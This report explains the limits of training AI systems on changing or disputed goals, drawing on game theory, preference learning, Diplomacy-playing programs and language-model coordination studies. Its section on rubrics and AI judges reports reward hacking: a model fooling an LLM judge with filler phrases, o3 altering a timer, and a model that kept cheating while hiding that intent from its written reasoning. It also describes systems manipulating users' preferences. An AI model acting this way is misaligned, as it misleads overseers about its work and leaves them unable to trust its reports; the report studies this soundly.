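DeepMind tested goal-conditioned learning on a large scale in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world where up to three players move among coloured cubes, spheres and floors. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues built each goal from simple relations, such as holding an object, being near it or seeing an opponent, joined by "and" and "or". In hide and seek, for example, the seeker's goal is to see the opponent and the hider's is not to be seen. The agent receives its own goal and a picture of its surroundings as input, and earns a reward of 1 for each moment the goal is met.

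The agent trained on about 700,000 games. A task generator chose games that were neither too hard nor too easy for it at the time, and in one experiment, removing the generator lowered scores on the agent's weaker tasks by about 65%. When tested on games it had not trained on, the agent earned some reward in 95% of them, including every one that a human could solve. It could play capture the flag and hide and seek without practising either. In one test, any of three outcomes met its goal. The agent set off to put a black pyramid on an orange floor, then saw a yellow sphere and took the pyramid there instead, which also met the goal.

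The agent was less impressive at strategy. In a game based on rock-paper-scissors, the opponent held a yellow sphere, and a purple one would have beaten it. The agent did not look for the purple sphere and stole the yellow one instead. In another game, players earned reward while a sphere was neither on the bottom floor nor in their hands. An earlier version of the agent kept lifting the sphere and dropping it, collecting reward while it fell.

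The unseen games in XLand still combined familiar relations, which the simulator could check at every moment. No combination of "near" and "holding" means that a neighbour has stopped being a threat. Each goal also stayed fixed for a whole two-minute game, so training did not reward the agent for preparing for a change. Suppose that a general can advance by a mountain road or a coast road. The mountain road is worth 10 under the government's present aim and nothing under the aim it might adopt instead, while the coast road is worth 8 under the present aim and 7 under the other. A policy that maximises reward under the present aim alone will choose the mountain road. But if there is a 30% chance that the government will change its aim, the coast road is worth 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 7 = 7.7 and the mountain road only 7. The coast road is the better choice whenever that chance exceeds 2/9, or about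 22%. A designer could train a system on games with such changes, but would have to guess how often governments change their aims and which new aims they adopt.

Military wargames need this kind of flexibility. Goodman and colleagues describe a player who is attacking a strategic location and receives orders to fall back and reinforce another front. They expected systems trained for one objective to struggle with another, though less so if training had included both. Programs that plan ahead with a simulator should adapt more easily, because they can recalculate their moves under the new scoring. None of the research games they compared with wargames in 2020 varied the players' objectives.

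In *Mastering the Digital Art of War*, Black (2024) tried another approach in a combat simulation. He arranged learning programs in a military hierarchy, in which higher levels set goals for lower ones by assigning them areas. This did not improve performance in initial tests. Black and Darken (2024) write that games have fixed rules and defined parameters, while wargames have more possible starting positions and more possible developments from each, which suggests caution about the whole field. XLand, though much more varied than chess, also had fixed physics.

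### Goals that nobody has written down

People can often recognise a good result without being able to define one. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues used this ability to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. A person watched pairs of short clips and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. The robot learned from about 900 of these choices, which took less than an hour, without anyone writing a formula for a backflip.

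The method needs a way to turn choices into rewards. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each outcome a score *r* and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = e^*r*(A) / (e^*r*(A) + e^*r*(B))

If A and B have the same score, judges choose each half the time. Suppose 100 diplomats compare possible peace settlements, and 75 prefer A to B. The odds are three to one, so the gap between the scores is the natural logarithm of 3, or 1.10. If 60 prefer B to C, the odds are 1.5 to one and the gap is 0.41. The gap between A and C must then be 1.50, or odds of 4.5 to one. The model therefore predicts that 82 of the 100 would prefer A to C, even though they never compared the two.

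In practice, a neural network called a reward model produces the scores. Training adjusts it to make the judges' choices as probable as possible, and it can then score outcomes that no judge has seen. A second system learns by trying to get high scores from it. Developers use the same procedure to make chatbots' answers more helpful.

The scores reflect how consistently judges choose, which may differ from how much they care. If 99% of the diplomats prefer losing ten soldiers to losing eleven, the scores of the two outcomes differ by 4.6. If 60% prefer a settlement that includes a border province to one without it, the scores differ by only 0.4. A system that added up these scores would give away the province to save one soldier. Judges could correct this by comparing such trades directly, but only if someone thinks to ask them.

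Instead of asking people to choose, a system can watch what they do and look for a reward that would explain their behaviour. This is called inverse reinforcement learning. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that many different rewards may explain the same behaviour equally well. For example, a general who stops at a river may want only to hold the near bank, or may be waiting for reinforcements before crossing. He would do the same in either case until the reinforcements arrived.

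Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, treats the problem as a game that a person and a machine play together. They share the same reward, but only the person knows what it is, which gives the machine a reason to ask and the person a reason to teach. Suppose a minister cares mainly about destroying enemy guns or mainly about bringing refugees home, and the machine considers these equally likely. The operation that matches her priority is worth 10 to her and the other 2. Acting at once is worth 6 on average. Asking first is worth 10 minus the value lost to the delay, so the machine should ask if that loss is less than 4. This assumes the minister answers honestly, which she may not do if she is competing with colleagues for control of the operation.

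Human judgement can supply a goal that people recognise but cannot define, but it cannot supply facts that the judges don't have. If a panel compares two garrisons after ten years without an attack, the record is the same whether or not a neighbour ever meant to attack, so the panel can't tell from it whether either garrison deterred anyone. A reward model trained on the panel's choices would predict what the panel thinks about deterrence, and a system trained on that model would learn to produce whatever the panel finds convincing.

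### When the learner can change what people want

A system that learns from people's approval can get more of it by doing better or by changing what they approve of. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analysed this with a model in which the system's actions can change a person's preferences. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He does not want them at first, so he rates the first one −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one +100. Over ten steps, the system earns −100 + 9 × 100 = 800. If it maximises the sum of Bob's ratings, each based on his preferences at the time, showing him the theories is the best policy over any period longer than two steps.

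Judging every step by Bob's initial preferences would prevent this, but only because he started with sensible ones. If he had started as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him that way. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding whose preferences should count, including these two. Each either encouraged influence that people would probably reject or restricted the system so much that in many situations it would do nothing.

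Governments face the same difficulty with their advisers. Suppose that a war cabinet rates its AI adviser every month. If the adviser cannot get the neighbour's navy scrapped, it could raise its ratings by persuading ministers that an open strait was enough. This could be good advice, because Clausewitz thought that a government should lower its aims when success would require too much sacrifice. It could also be manipulation, and the ministers' satisfaction afterwards would not show which. Carroll and colleagues stress that the mathematics does not settle this, because the same numbers can describe both a case where the influence looks sinister and one where it looks welcome. They still hope that AI systems can find acceptable compromises, since people manage, without a theory, to help friends whose wishes change.

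### Goals that people dispute

If the defence minister prefers destroying the guns and the interior minister prefers returning the refugees, their pooled choices split evenly and the two outcomes get equal Bradley–Terry scores. A system trained on those scores would treat the choice between them as unimportant, even though the ministers disagree over it.

With three factions, even clear majorities can give this result. Suppose that a cabinet has three equal factions, which rank three aims as follows:

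| Faction | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | Destroy the guns | Return the refugees | End the war quickly |
| Interior | Return the refugees | End the war quickly | Destroy the guns |
| Finance | End the war quickly | Destroy the guns | Return the refugees |

Two of the three factions prefer destroying the guns to returning the refugees, two prefer returning the refugees to a quick end to the war, and two prefer a quick end to destroying the guns. To match these majorities, the model would have to score each aim 0.69 (the logarithm of 2) higher than the one it beats, which would put each aim 2.08 above itself, which is impossible. The model's best fit gives all three aims the same score and predicts an even split on every pair, although the real split is always two to one. An analyst could mistake this poor fit for noise, because the average error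 per choice is 0.693, against 0.637 for a model that predicted the majorities correctly.

The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century. They are a problem for the reward hypothesis, the claim that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, points out that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by a goal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) treated a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles between them. They proved that a reward can exactly represent these preferences if and only if they meet five conditions. The governments described here as breaking these conditions are invented.

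| Condition | What it requires | A government that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | It can compare any two outcomes, if only to be indifferent | It has no view on whether trying war criminals is worth a longer war |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | The cabinet with three factions |
| Independence | Its choice between A and B stays the same when both become equally uncertain | It prefers a certain ceasefire to an 80% chance of a treaty, but a 20% chance of the treaty to a 25% chance of the ceasefire |
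| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | It would not accept any risk of nuclear war, however small, to gain a province |
| Temporal γ-indifference | An event can shrink the gap between two futures, but never reverse their order | It prefers compromise to revenge until the enemy bombs its capital, and revenge afterwards |

The last condition covers one kind of shifting aim. If it holds, the value *u* of an event *t* followed by a history *h* is

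*u*(*t* followed by *h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*)*u*(*h*)

where γ(*t*) lies between 0 and 1, so the ranking of possible futures stays the same whatever happens first, except that γ = 0 makes them all equal. The bombed government fails this, but it could still have a reward if the other four conditions hold. Bowling and colleagues show that the reward would then have to depend on the whole history instead of only the latest step. A system would need a longer memory and much more training, but the obstacle is practical.

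Abel and colleagues found similar limits when the reward depends only on the present state and action. Suppose a government wants a unit that guards two border posts in turn to use password 1 at one and password 2 at the other, and does not care which post gets which. If both arrangements earn the maximum reward, then either password is a best choice at each post, so using the same password at both also earns the maximum. The problem disappears if the state includes the password used at the other post. In small simulated environments, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies at a time and almost always found some that no reward based only on the present state and action could express. They also wrote an algorithm that finds a suitable reward if there is one.

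Rewards of this kind also cannot require unpredictability for its own sake. According to *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), no such reward makes it uniquely optimal to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. A patrol commander may want randomness because ambushers will exploit any pattern. A system could learn to vary its patrols by playing against opponents who do the same, even without a reward for variety.

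More memory does not help a cabinet whose preferences form a cycle. Bowling and colleagues justify transitivity by saying that no coherent goal can involve cyclical preferences. That is a fair demand to make of one person, but each faction in the example has a coherent ranking, and the cycle appears only when they combine them by majority vote. Incomplete preferences are also hard to dismiss as a mistake. A society may have thought carefully about justice and peace and still have no exchange rate between them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends openness to other ways of describing goals for this reason.

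The cabinet can still reach a decision, but the result depends on the order of the votes. If it first chooses between destroying the guns and the refugee goal, and then between the winner and a quick peace, the quick peace wins. If it starts with the refugee goal and the quick peace, destroying the guns wins. A system could be rewarded for achieving whichever goal the procedure selects, but each faction would then fight over the agenda. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every method of combining individual rankings of three or more options either allows some problem of this kind or breaks some modest condition, such as that no one person dictates the result.

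Another way is to leave the choice to people. Goodman and colleagues describe methods that search for several good strategies instead of one. One strategy might keep casualties and fuel use low, while another destroys more of the enemy's forces with higher casualties and fuel use. A system could learn both without knowing how to weigh casualties against enemy losses. The ministers would then choose between finished plans, which they might find easier than arguing over principles, but the system would not have settled their dispute.

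### Rubrics, AI judges and cheating

Developers of language models face a milder version of these problems. A program can check whether code runs or a sum is correct, but there is no such test for a legal memo or a medical explanation. One response is to write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and have another AI model grade the work against it. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Anisha Gunjal and colleagues trained models this way on medical and scientific questions and found that it worked better than asking the grading model for one overall rating.

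Suppose a rubric for a campaign plan gives 5 points for stating a military aim, 3 for estimating losses and 2 for explaining how the war would end. A plan that does only the first two earns 8 out of 10. Its author could earn the other 2 by working out an ending, or by adding a confident paragraph about a "phased transition" that the judge accepts as one. Criteria written by experts make it harder to earn points with such a paragraph, but they take a lot of expert work. For HealthBench, a test of medical advice that OpenAI released in 2025, 262 physicians helped to write criteria for 5,000 conversations. Doctors can also draw on patient outcomes and medical research. Strategists have far fewer cases and disagree about what many of them show.

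AI judges can also be easy to fool. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Yulai Zhao and colleagues described a training run in which a model stopped answering questions and wrote only the kind of short opening phrase that usually comes before careful reasoning. The judge marked this as correct. They found that even a single punctuation mark could sometimes pass. Go's scoring rules don't have this weakness, because the score depends on stones and territory, not on how a player describes them.

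Even without such tricks, a reward model becomes less reliable the harder a system tries to please it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured this by letting one large reward model stand in for human judgement and training smaller ones to imitate it. When a system produced many answers and kept the one that a small model liked best, the true score followed the formula

true score = *d*(*a* − *bd*)

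where *d* measures how far this selection has moved the system from its original behaviour, and *a* and *b* depend on the reward model. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 0.2, the true score rises to 5 at *d* = 5, then falls, and is back to zero at *d* = 10. The small model's own score keeps rising all the while. Researchers could see the turning point only because they had the large model to compare it with. A government that trained a system on its generals' opinions would have nothing comparable, except the war itself.

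Reward hacking also occurs when the scoring is automatic. In June 2025 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported that OpenAI's o3 model, when asked to make a program run faster, altered the timer so that the program appeared fast. Earlier that year OpenAI researchers had tried to prevent such behaviour by penalising a model whenever its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model went on cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning.

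Cheating also makes it harder to tell how capable a system is. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it found that its estimate for one model ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model had cheated, even though researchers had designed the tasks to be scored. An army that judged an AI strategist by its results would have to decide similar questions, such as whether to count a victory won by breaking a truce, with much less agreement about the rules.

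### What is blocked, and for how long

A machine can in principle learn by reward when the goal changes, and XLand showed that this works in simulated worlds where someone can state each new goal and a computer can check it. This can't yet be done for real wars, because training would need a simulator in which the enemy responds realistically to a change of aim, and nobody has one. Governments that can't foresee their own changes of aim also can't say which changes to train for. If the system can influence the aim, its designers need a standard for which influence is legitimate, and none of the eight candidates that Carroll and colleagues examined was satisfactory.

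The problem of learning an unstated goal is largely solved where judges can recognise success in the finished work. Training on judges' comparisons of different attempts taught a robot to do backflips and made chatbots useful to millions of people. The method does not currently work for strategy, because competent judges disagree and a capable system could learn to impress them instead of winning. Better judges and rubrics that are harder to game might change this.

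When a result cannot be observed, as with the garrison, a system cannot learn which of two histories happened if both would leave exactly the same evidence, however much it trains on that evidence.

A machine also can't learn a contested goal by reward when the group's preferences are circular or its members refuse to compare the things they value, because no reward can represent such preferences, whatever the learning algorithm. A vote, a constitution or a single minister with the final say can replace them with a goal that a system can learn, and states use all three. The system would then pursue the aim of whoever won that contest.

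## Is there a best strategy when the players' interests partly agree?

Even if the cabinet agrees on one goal for its system and a reliable way to score it, the system still has to deal with other governments that have their own goals. Game theorists call a set of strategies an equilibrium if no player would gain by changing strategy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, a program that has learned one side of an equilibrium is guaranteed at least a certain average result against any opponent. When interests partly agree, that guarantee may be useless, and a strategy that worked perfectly in training can fail with a new partner.

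### Why self-play has a fixed target in zero-sum games

Suppose an army sends a convoy every week by a forest road or a river road, and guerrillas lie in wait on one of them. If they guess right, they destroy six trucks on the forest road or three on the river road. If they guess wrong, they destroy none. The army wants to lose as few trucks as possible, and the guerrillas want to destroy as many as they can.

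If the convoy takes the forest road with probability *p*, it loses 6*p* trucks on average when the guerrillas wait in the forest and 3(1 − *p*) when they wait by the river. At *p* = 1/3 it loses two either way. By waiting in the forest one week in three, the guerrillas can guarantee destroying two trucks on average, whatever the army does. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has such a number, called the minimax value. Each side can guarantee itself that result on average, and neither can do better against good play.

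Some games have several equilibria, but in a two-player zero-sum game it doesn't matter which one a player has learned. Let *u*(*x*, *y*) be what the first player wins, and the second loses, when they use strategies *x* and *y*. If (*x*, *y*) and (*x*′, *y*′) are both equilibria, then

*u*(*x*, *y*) ≥ *u*(*x*′, *y*) ≥ *u*(*x*′, *y*′)

The left-hand inequality holds because the first player can't gain by switching from *x* to *x*′ against *y*. The right-hand one holds because the second player, who wants *u* to be small, can't gain by switching from *y*′ to *y* against *x*′. The same argument with the equilibria exchanged gives the reverse inequalities, so all three numbers are equal. Two programs that learned different equilibria therefore still get their equilibrium payoffs when they play each other.

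In two-player zero-sum games, self-play has a fixed target, the minimax equilibrium. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) note in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that sound self-play algorithms converge to it, so with enough computing power they could in principle solve any finite game of this type. Naive self-play can still cycle between strategies, and one old remedy is to respond to the average of the opponent's past play instead of its latest move.

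An unbeatable strategy may not be the one that scores the most points. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, point out that a player who chose moves at random would not win a rock-paper-scissors tournament. If an opponent plays rock and paper 40% of the time each and scissors 20%, always playing paper gains an average of 0.2 points a round, while random play gains nothing on average. But a player who always plays paper will lose every round to anyone who notices. Random play gives up some points for safety, which is at least sensible.

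### Dividing 100

Suppose two governments must divide a yearly income of 100 from a shared oilfield. Each names its demand without knowing the other's. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each gets what it asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing. Economists call this the Nash demand game, after the mathematician John Nash.

Every exact split is an equilibrium. If A asks for 60 and B for 40, either would get nothing by asking for more and lose income by asking for less. The same is true of a 99–1 split. Choosing a settlement within a bargaining range is a similar problem, because the two sides prefer different ones.

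Suppose each government trains its own system by self-play, with a second program playing the other country. In A's training run, A ends up asking for 60 and the stand-in for B asks for 40. In B's run, B ends up asking for 60 and the stand-in for A asks for 40. Each system plays one side of an equilibrium and always reaches a deal with its training partner. When the two systems meet, both ask for 60 and both get nothing. The proof rules out such a failure in the convoy game, but in this game strategies from different equilibria can fail against each other.

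Learning during play may not help. If each system responds to the other's last demand, both will drop from 60 to 40, leaving 20 unclaimed, and then both will go back up to 60. They earn 0 and 40 in alternate rounds, an average of 20 each, whereas an even split would give each 50. If only B's system learns, it settles on 40 and A gets 60 from then on. A system that doesn't learn therefore does better, as long as the other one learns.

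A can still work out how much it can guarantee itself, as the army did with its convoys. A minimax strategy exists in this game, but it doesn't help either player because it guarantees them nothing. Whatever positive amount A asks for, B could ask for too much and leave A with nothing.

### The best equilibrium and the safest one

Players in the demand game want different equilibria, whereas players in a stag hunt agree on which is best but may still fail to reach it. The name comes from Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any one of them can catch a hare alone.

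Two neighbouring states deciding whether to demobilise after a war can be in this position. The payoffs below come from a stag hunt tested in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026). The first number in each cell is A's.

| | B demobilises | B keeps its army |
|---|---|---|
| A demobilises | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A keeps its army | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

It is an equilibrium for both states to demobilise, and also for both to keep their armies. In a 1988 book on choosing among equilibria, the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called an equilibrium payoff-dominant if it is better for every player than the alternative. They called it risk-dominant if, roughly, it is the safer choice for a player unsure what the other will do. If A thinks B will demobilise with probability *q*, demobilising is worth 4*q* to A and keeping the army is worth 3*q*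 + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*. A should demobilise only if *q* exceeds two-thirds. If *q* is one-half, A expects 2 from demobilising and 2.5 from keeping its army, so keeping the armies is risk-dominant.

Neither state wants to cheat the other in this game, since a state that keeps its army while its neighbour disarms gets 3 instead of the 4 it would get by disarming too. They can still both end up armed because each is only 60% sure the other will disarm. Clever strategy would help a state little, but being able to reassure its neighbour would help a lot.

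### Why no rule for choosing is binding

In 1988, Harsanyi and Selten proposed that players should prefer the payoff-dominant equilibrium when it differs from the risk-dominant one. Harsanyi later proposed a theory that relied on risk dominance instead. The disagreement matters in practice because a state that follows the 1988 rule gets a payoff of 0 when it meets one that follows the later rule.

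Research on how groups learn gives some support to the safer choice. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026), a study of language models in stag hunts, cites a 1993 result that small, persistent random shocks can push a population towards the risk-dominant equilibrium in the long run. In the example, if everyone has demobilised, a little over a third of the population must keep an army by mistake before doing so becomes the better choice for the rest. If everyone has an army, more than two-thirds must demobilise by mistake before the rest do better by following. But the result predicts how a large population drifts over time, and two governments facing each other once may have good reason to expect something else.

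Thomas Schelling looked for the answer in something other than the payoffs. Suppose two people who can't communicate win a prize if they name the same number between 1 and 100. Only 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs of answers win, yet people often succeed by choosing 1, 50 or 100. Schelling called such conspicuous answers focal points. An even split is an obvious focal point in the demand game, and rivers and old borders are often focal points in disputes over land. But a dispute can have two focal points. When the Korean armistice talks began, the Communist side wanted the dividing line at the 38th parallel and the United Nations side wanted it where the armies stood.

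Nash proposed a formula. If A would get *d*<sub>A</sub> without a deal and B would get *d*<sub>B</sub>, they should choose the division that maximises

(A's share − *d*<sub>A</sub>) × (B's share − *d*<sub>B</sub>)

Nash showed that his bargaining solution is the only rule that meets four conditions. No other possible deal would be better for both sides, identical players get identical shares, the result does not depend on the units in which each side measures its gains, and removing an option the rule did not choose does not change the result. If two sides are dividing 100 and neither would have anything without a deal, each gets 50. If A would have 20 without a deal and B nothing, A gets 60.

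But the two sides may not agree on what each would have without a deal. If A's system estimates that A has a fallback of 20 and B has none, while B's system estimates the opposite, each will ask for 60 even though both apply the formula correctly. Nash's conditions are also open to dispute. In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced the one about removed options and obtained a rule that sometimes divides the gains differently. Even a player who accepts Nash's argument should ask for 40 if it expects the other side to ask for 60. Each of these rules is a good guide only for players who expect the others to follow it.

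### What should a learner among learners aim for?

Shoham and his co-authors complained that researchers on multi-agent learning, the study of systems that learn alongside other learners, often proved that some procedure reached an equilibrium without saying why anyone should want that. Extending single-agent methods had worked well in zero-sum games and in games where everyone gets the same reward, but less well in general-sum games. They illustrated one difficulty with a game that the same two players repeat many times, in which the first number is again the row player's:

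| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down is better for the row player whatever the column player does. But if the row player always chooses Down, the column player will learn to choose Left, and the row player will get 2 and the column player 1. If the row player keeps choosing Up, an attentive column player will learn to choose Right, and they will get 3 and 2. The row player therefore does better by repeating Up, even though Down would score more in each round taken alone. A system that only picks the move that would have scored best against the opponent's past play can't find this strategy.

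Shoham and colleagues distinguished five aims that researchers had mixed up: computing equilibria, describing how people and animals learn, finding learning rules that are in equilibrium with one another, coordinating a team with a common goal, and earning a high reward against a given class of opponents. A government that commands a swarm of drones has the fourth aim, while one that bargains with rivals has the fifth, for which they argued that reaching an equilibrium is not a goal in itself. Stone (2007), in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, replied that, from an AI perspective, multiagent learning is too broad to be usefully framed in terms of game theory.

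### The evidence from Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players, each running a European power, compete for 34 supply centres. A player who controls 18 wins. Everyone writes orders in secret and reveals them at the same time, and an attack usually needs the support of another unit, which may belong to another player. The total score is fixed, but two players can both gain at the expense of a third, so the minimax guarantee no longer applies. In the "no-press" version, the players can't talk and have to signal through their moves.

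Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA entirely by self-play. They first tried it on a two-player variant, France against Austria, which keeps the map and rules but is zero-sum. In 26 games against top human players of this variant, DORA's average score was 78% after an adjustment for luck.

The researchers then trained DORA on the seven-player game and tested programs by placing one copy of a program among six copies of another. A program as good as its rivals would score one-seventh, or 14.3%. SearchBot, the main comparison, had learned from human games. A fourth program started from human play and then improved by self-play.

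| Single player | Six opponents | Single player's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a separate training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a separate training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Program started from human play | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Program started from human play | DORA | 3.2% |

A lone DORA did badly among human-like players, but a lone human-like player did far worse among DORAs. Two DORAs that differed only in the random numbers used in training also could not work together. This is probably because a support order works only if it matches the attack exactly, so each group settles on habits that outsiders don't share. The two systems that both asked for 60 failed for the same reason.

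The 2022 study dealt with this by penalising the program for straying from human habits. A separate network first learned to imitate human players, giving a probability τ for each move. During planning, the program then maximised its expected score minus λ times a measure of how far its own move probabilities departed from τ. In the simplest case, it chooses each move with a probability proportional to

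τ × e^(*Q*/λ)

where *Q* is the move's expected score. Suppose that people choose move X 90% of the time and move Y 10%, but Y scores 0.1 more. With λ = 1 the program chooses Y about 11% of the time, almost as people do. With λ = 0.1 it chooses Y about 23% of the time, and with λ = 0.01 nearly always. The program assumed that the other players had a range of values of λ, some of them high, while it played with a low one itself. It therefore expected the others to behave much like people, and looked for strong replies.

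The new program, Diplodocus, entered a 200-game tournament with 62 people, in which each game had one program and six humans. Its two versions averaged 27% and 26%, against 13% for DORA, and ranked first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games. Each average had a standard error of about four points, so the results do not show that Diplodocus was better than the best humans. Three expert players judged the games without knowing which program was which, and all three named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest and the one they would most like to cooperate with.

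Later in 2022, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues) described Cicero, which played the full game with negotiation. Cicero combined a language model that wrote the messages with a planner improved through self-play under a similar penalty. In 40 anonymous online games, it sent 5,277 messages, scored more than twice the human average, and finished in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

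The remedy needs a record of how people play. Cicero's developers had 125,261 online games of Diplomacy, more than 40,000 of them with dialogue. Arreguín-Toft lists only 197 lopsided wars, most of them fought under conditions that no longer exist.

### Do language models know what others will choose?

Language models learn from human writing, so they might pick up human conventions. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. In each question, a player sees a few options and scores only by choosing the same one as an unseen partner. The models often matched or beat the human groups, but people did clearly better on the Nottingham questions.

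One question offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People mostly chose Florida, while the models tended to choose whichever option came first. When told to pick the option most unlike the others, the models almost always chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States. That works well between two models with the same instruction, but a model that chose Ontario would score nothing with a human partner who chose Florida. Longer reasoning did not help, and one model often gave elaborate arguments and then picked the first option anyway. Telling the models to answer as someone from the same city helped, though not on every question.

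Models from the same family coordinated better than models from different families. Two governments that relied on the same company's model might therefore agree more easily than two that relied on models from rival companies, although nobody has tested this on anything like a real negotiation.

Aharon and colleagues also used a game closer to the demand game. Two players each assign discs on a board to one player or the other. If they agree about a disc, its new owner scores its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. With five discs there are 32 equilibria, one for every way of dividing the discs. Aharon's team paired OpenAI's open-weight models with recorded human choices. The larger and smaller models each earned about 28.5 points, but the larger model's human partners earned 32.0, compared with 18.8 for the smaller model's partners. Instructing the larger model to maximise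 its own score slightly lowered that score. Most of the improvement thus came from avoiding disputes, and the human partners got nearly all the benefit.

The April 2026 study that supplied the payoffs for the stag hunt found that language models from different providers and generations converged on competitive play but diverged on cooperation. This would be expected if competitive games have one target and cooperative games have many. *Be Careful Who You Trust* urges caution in explaining such results, because existing theories of how players settle on an equilibrium do not establish that language models form beliefs the way those theories assume.

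### Better against whom?

The demand game shows why anyone who claims superhuman skill needs to name the opponents. Suppose a system and its partners can each ask for 40, 50 or 60. The table gives the system's average income in three populations of partners.

| Share of partners asking for 40, 50 and 60 | System asks for 40 | Asks for 50 | Asks for 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 40 | 45 | 48 |
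| 20%, 70%, 10% | 40 | 45 | 12 |
| 20%, 20%, 60% | 40 | 20 | 12 |

A system that always asks for 60 is the best negotiator in the first population and the worst in the other two. No demand is best everywhere, and more training in one population does not teach a system what to ask for in another. A system that could recognise which population it was in would do better than any system with a fixed demand, but it would need earlier experience with similar partners or several rounds with the current ones.

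Shoham and his co-authors made their own standard for a learning system depend on its opponents. The system should do nearly as well as possible against a stated class of opponents, get at least its guaranteed minimum against anyone else, and do well against copies of itself. Their algorithm provably met this standard in repeated two-player games when the class consisted of opponents whose behaviour never changes. Governments do change their behaviour, so against them the algorithm may be guaranteed only the minimum, which is zero in a game like the division of the oilfield.

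A "superhuman" program may play better than people against one group of opponents but not against every group. Diplodocus was among the strongest players in a pool of online Diplomacy enthusiasts, but would probably have done badly at a table with six DORAs. In the two-player variant, DORA beat top humans but lost about nine games in ten to a program that its developers had trained specifically to exploit it. An unbeatable strategy exists in theory for that variant, but DORA had not found it.

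A government would also have trouble keeping the population fixed. The people who played Diplodocus knew that one of the other six players was a program but not which one, so they could not treat it differently. A foreign ministry would soon learn that its neighbour was taking advice from a system, and could simulate the same opening demand many times to see what the system accepts. It could also decide to be stubborn from the start, knowing that a system that learns quickly will settle for 40.

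## How do today's general-purpose AI systems handle disputed goals?

A foreign ministry that takes advice from an AI system still has to decide what it wants from its neighbour. AlphaZero's designers fixed its goal in advance by building in the rules of the game. A general-purpose system, such as a large language model, takes its goal from written instructions and can also discuss whether the goal is a good one. It might therefore help a divided cabinet in ways that a game-playing program cannot, although the best argument for doubting this predates ChatGPT.

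### Prediction and judgement

*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction fills in missing information, such as whether an object in a photograph is a tank, while judgement specifies how much each outcome is worth. Machine learning has made prediction easier, which increases the demand for judgement, as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter. Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that armies that rely more on AI will need more human judgement, and they repeat the argument in *Prediction and Judgment* (2021). In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay gives the example of a weather program, which can estimate the chance of rain but can't decide whether you should carry an umbrella, because that depends on how much you mind getting wet.

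Clausewitz's rule for choosing war aims combines two predictions, the chance of success and the further cost, with a judgement of the aim's value. In the earlier example of the province and the river town, taking the whole province still offered a net gain of 10 after six months of war. A minister who valued the province at 60 instead of 100 would expect a net loss of 10, and even an accurate forecast could not settle her dispute with a colleague who valued it at 100. Better planning sometimes could, because if it raised the chance of success to 0.9, both ministers would favour the offensive.

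Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by how much data there is and how hard the judgement is:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Well-defined judgement** | Machines have the advantage (logistics and administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together (intelligence and planning) | People have the advantage (strategy and command) |

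A supply office can decide once how much a late delivery matters, and a machine can apply that judgement to thousands of deliveries. Strategists have few comparable wars to learn from and must decide again in each war how much each outcome matters. Lindsay writes that goals in war are "ambiguous, contested, and evolving". He also points out that machine learning works best when the things it learns about change slowly, so if AI speeds up war, it weakens one of the conditions that machine learning depends on.

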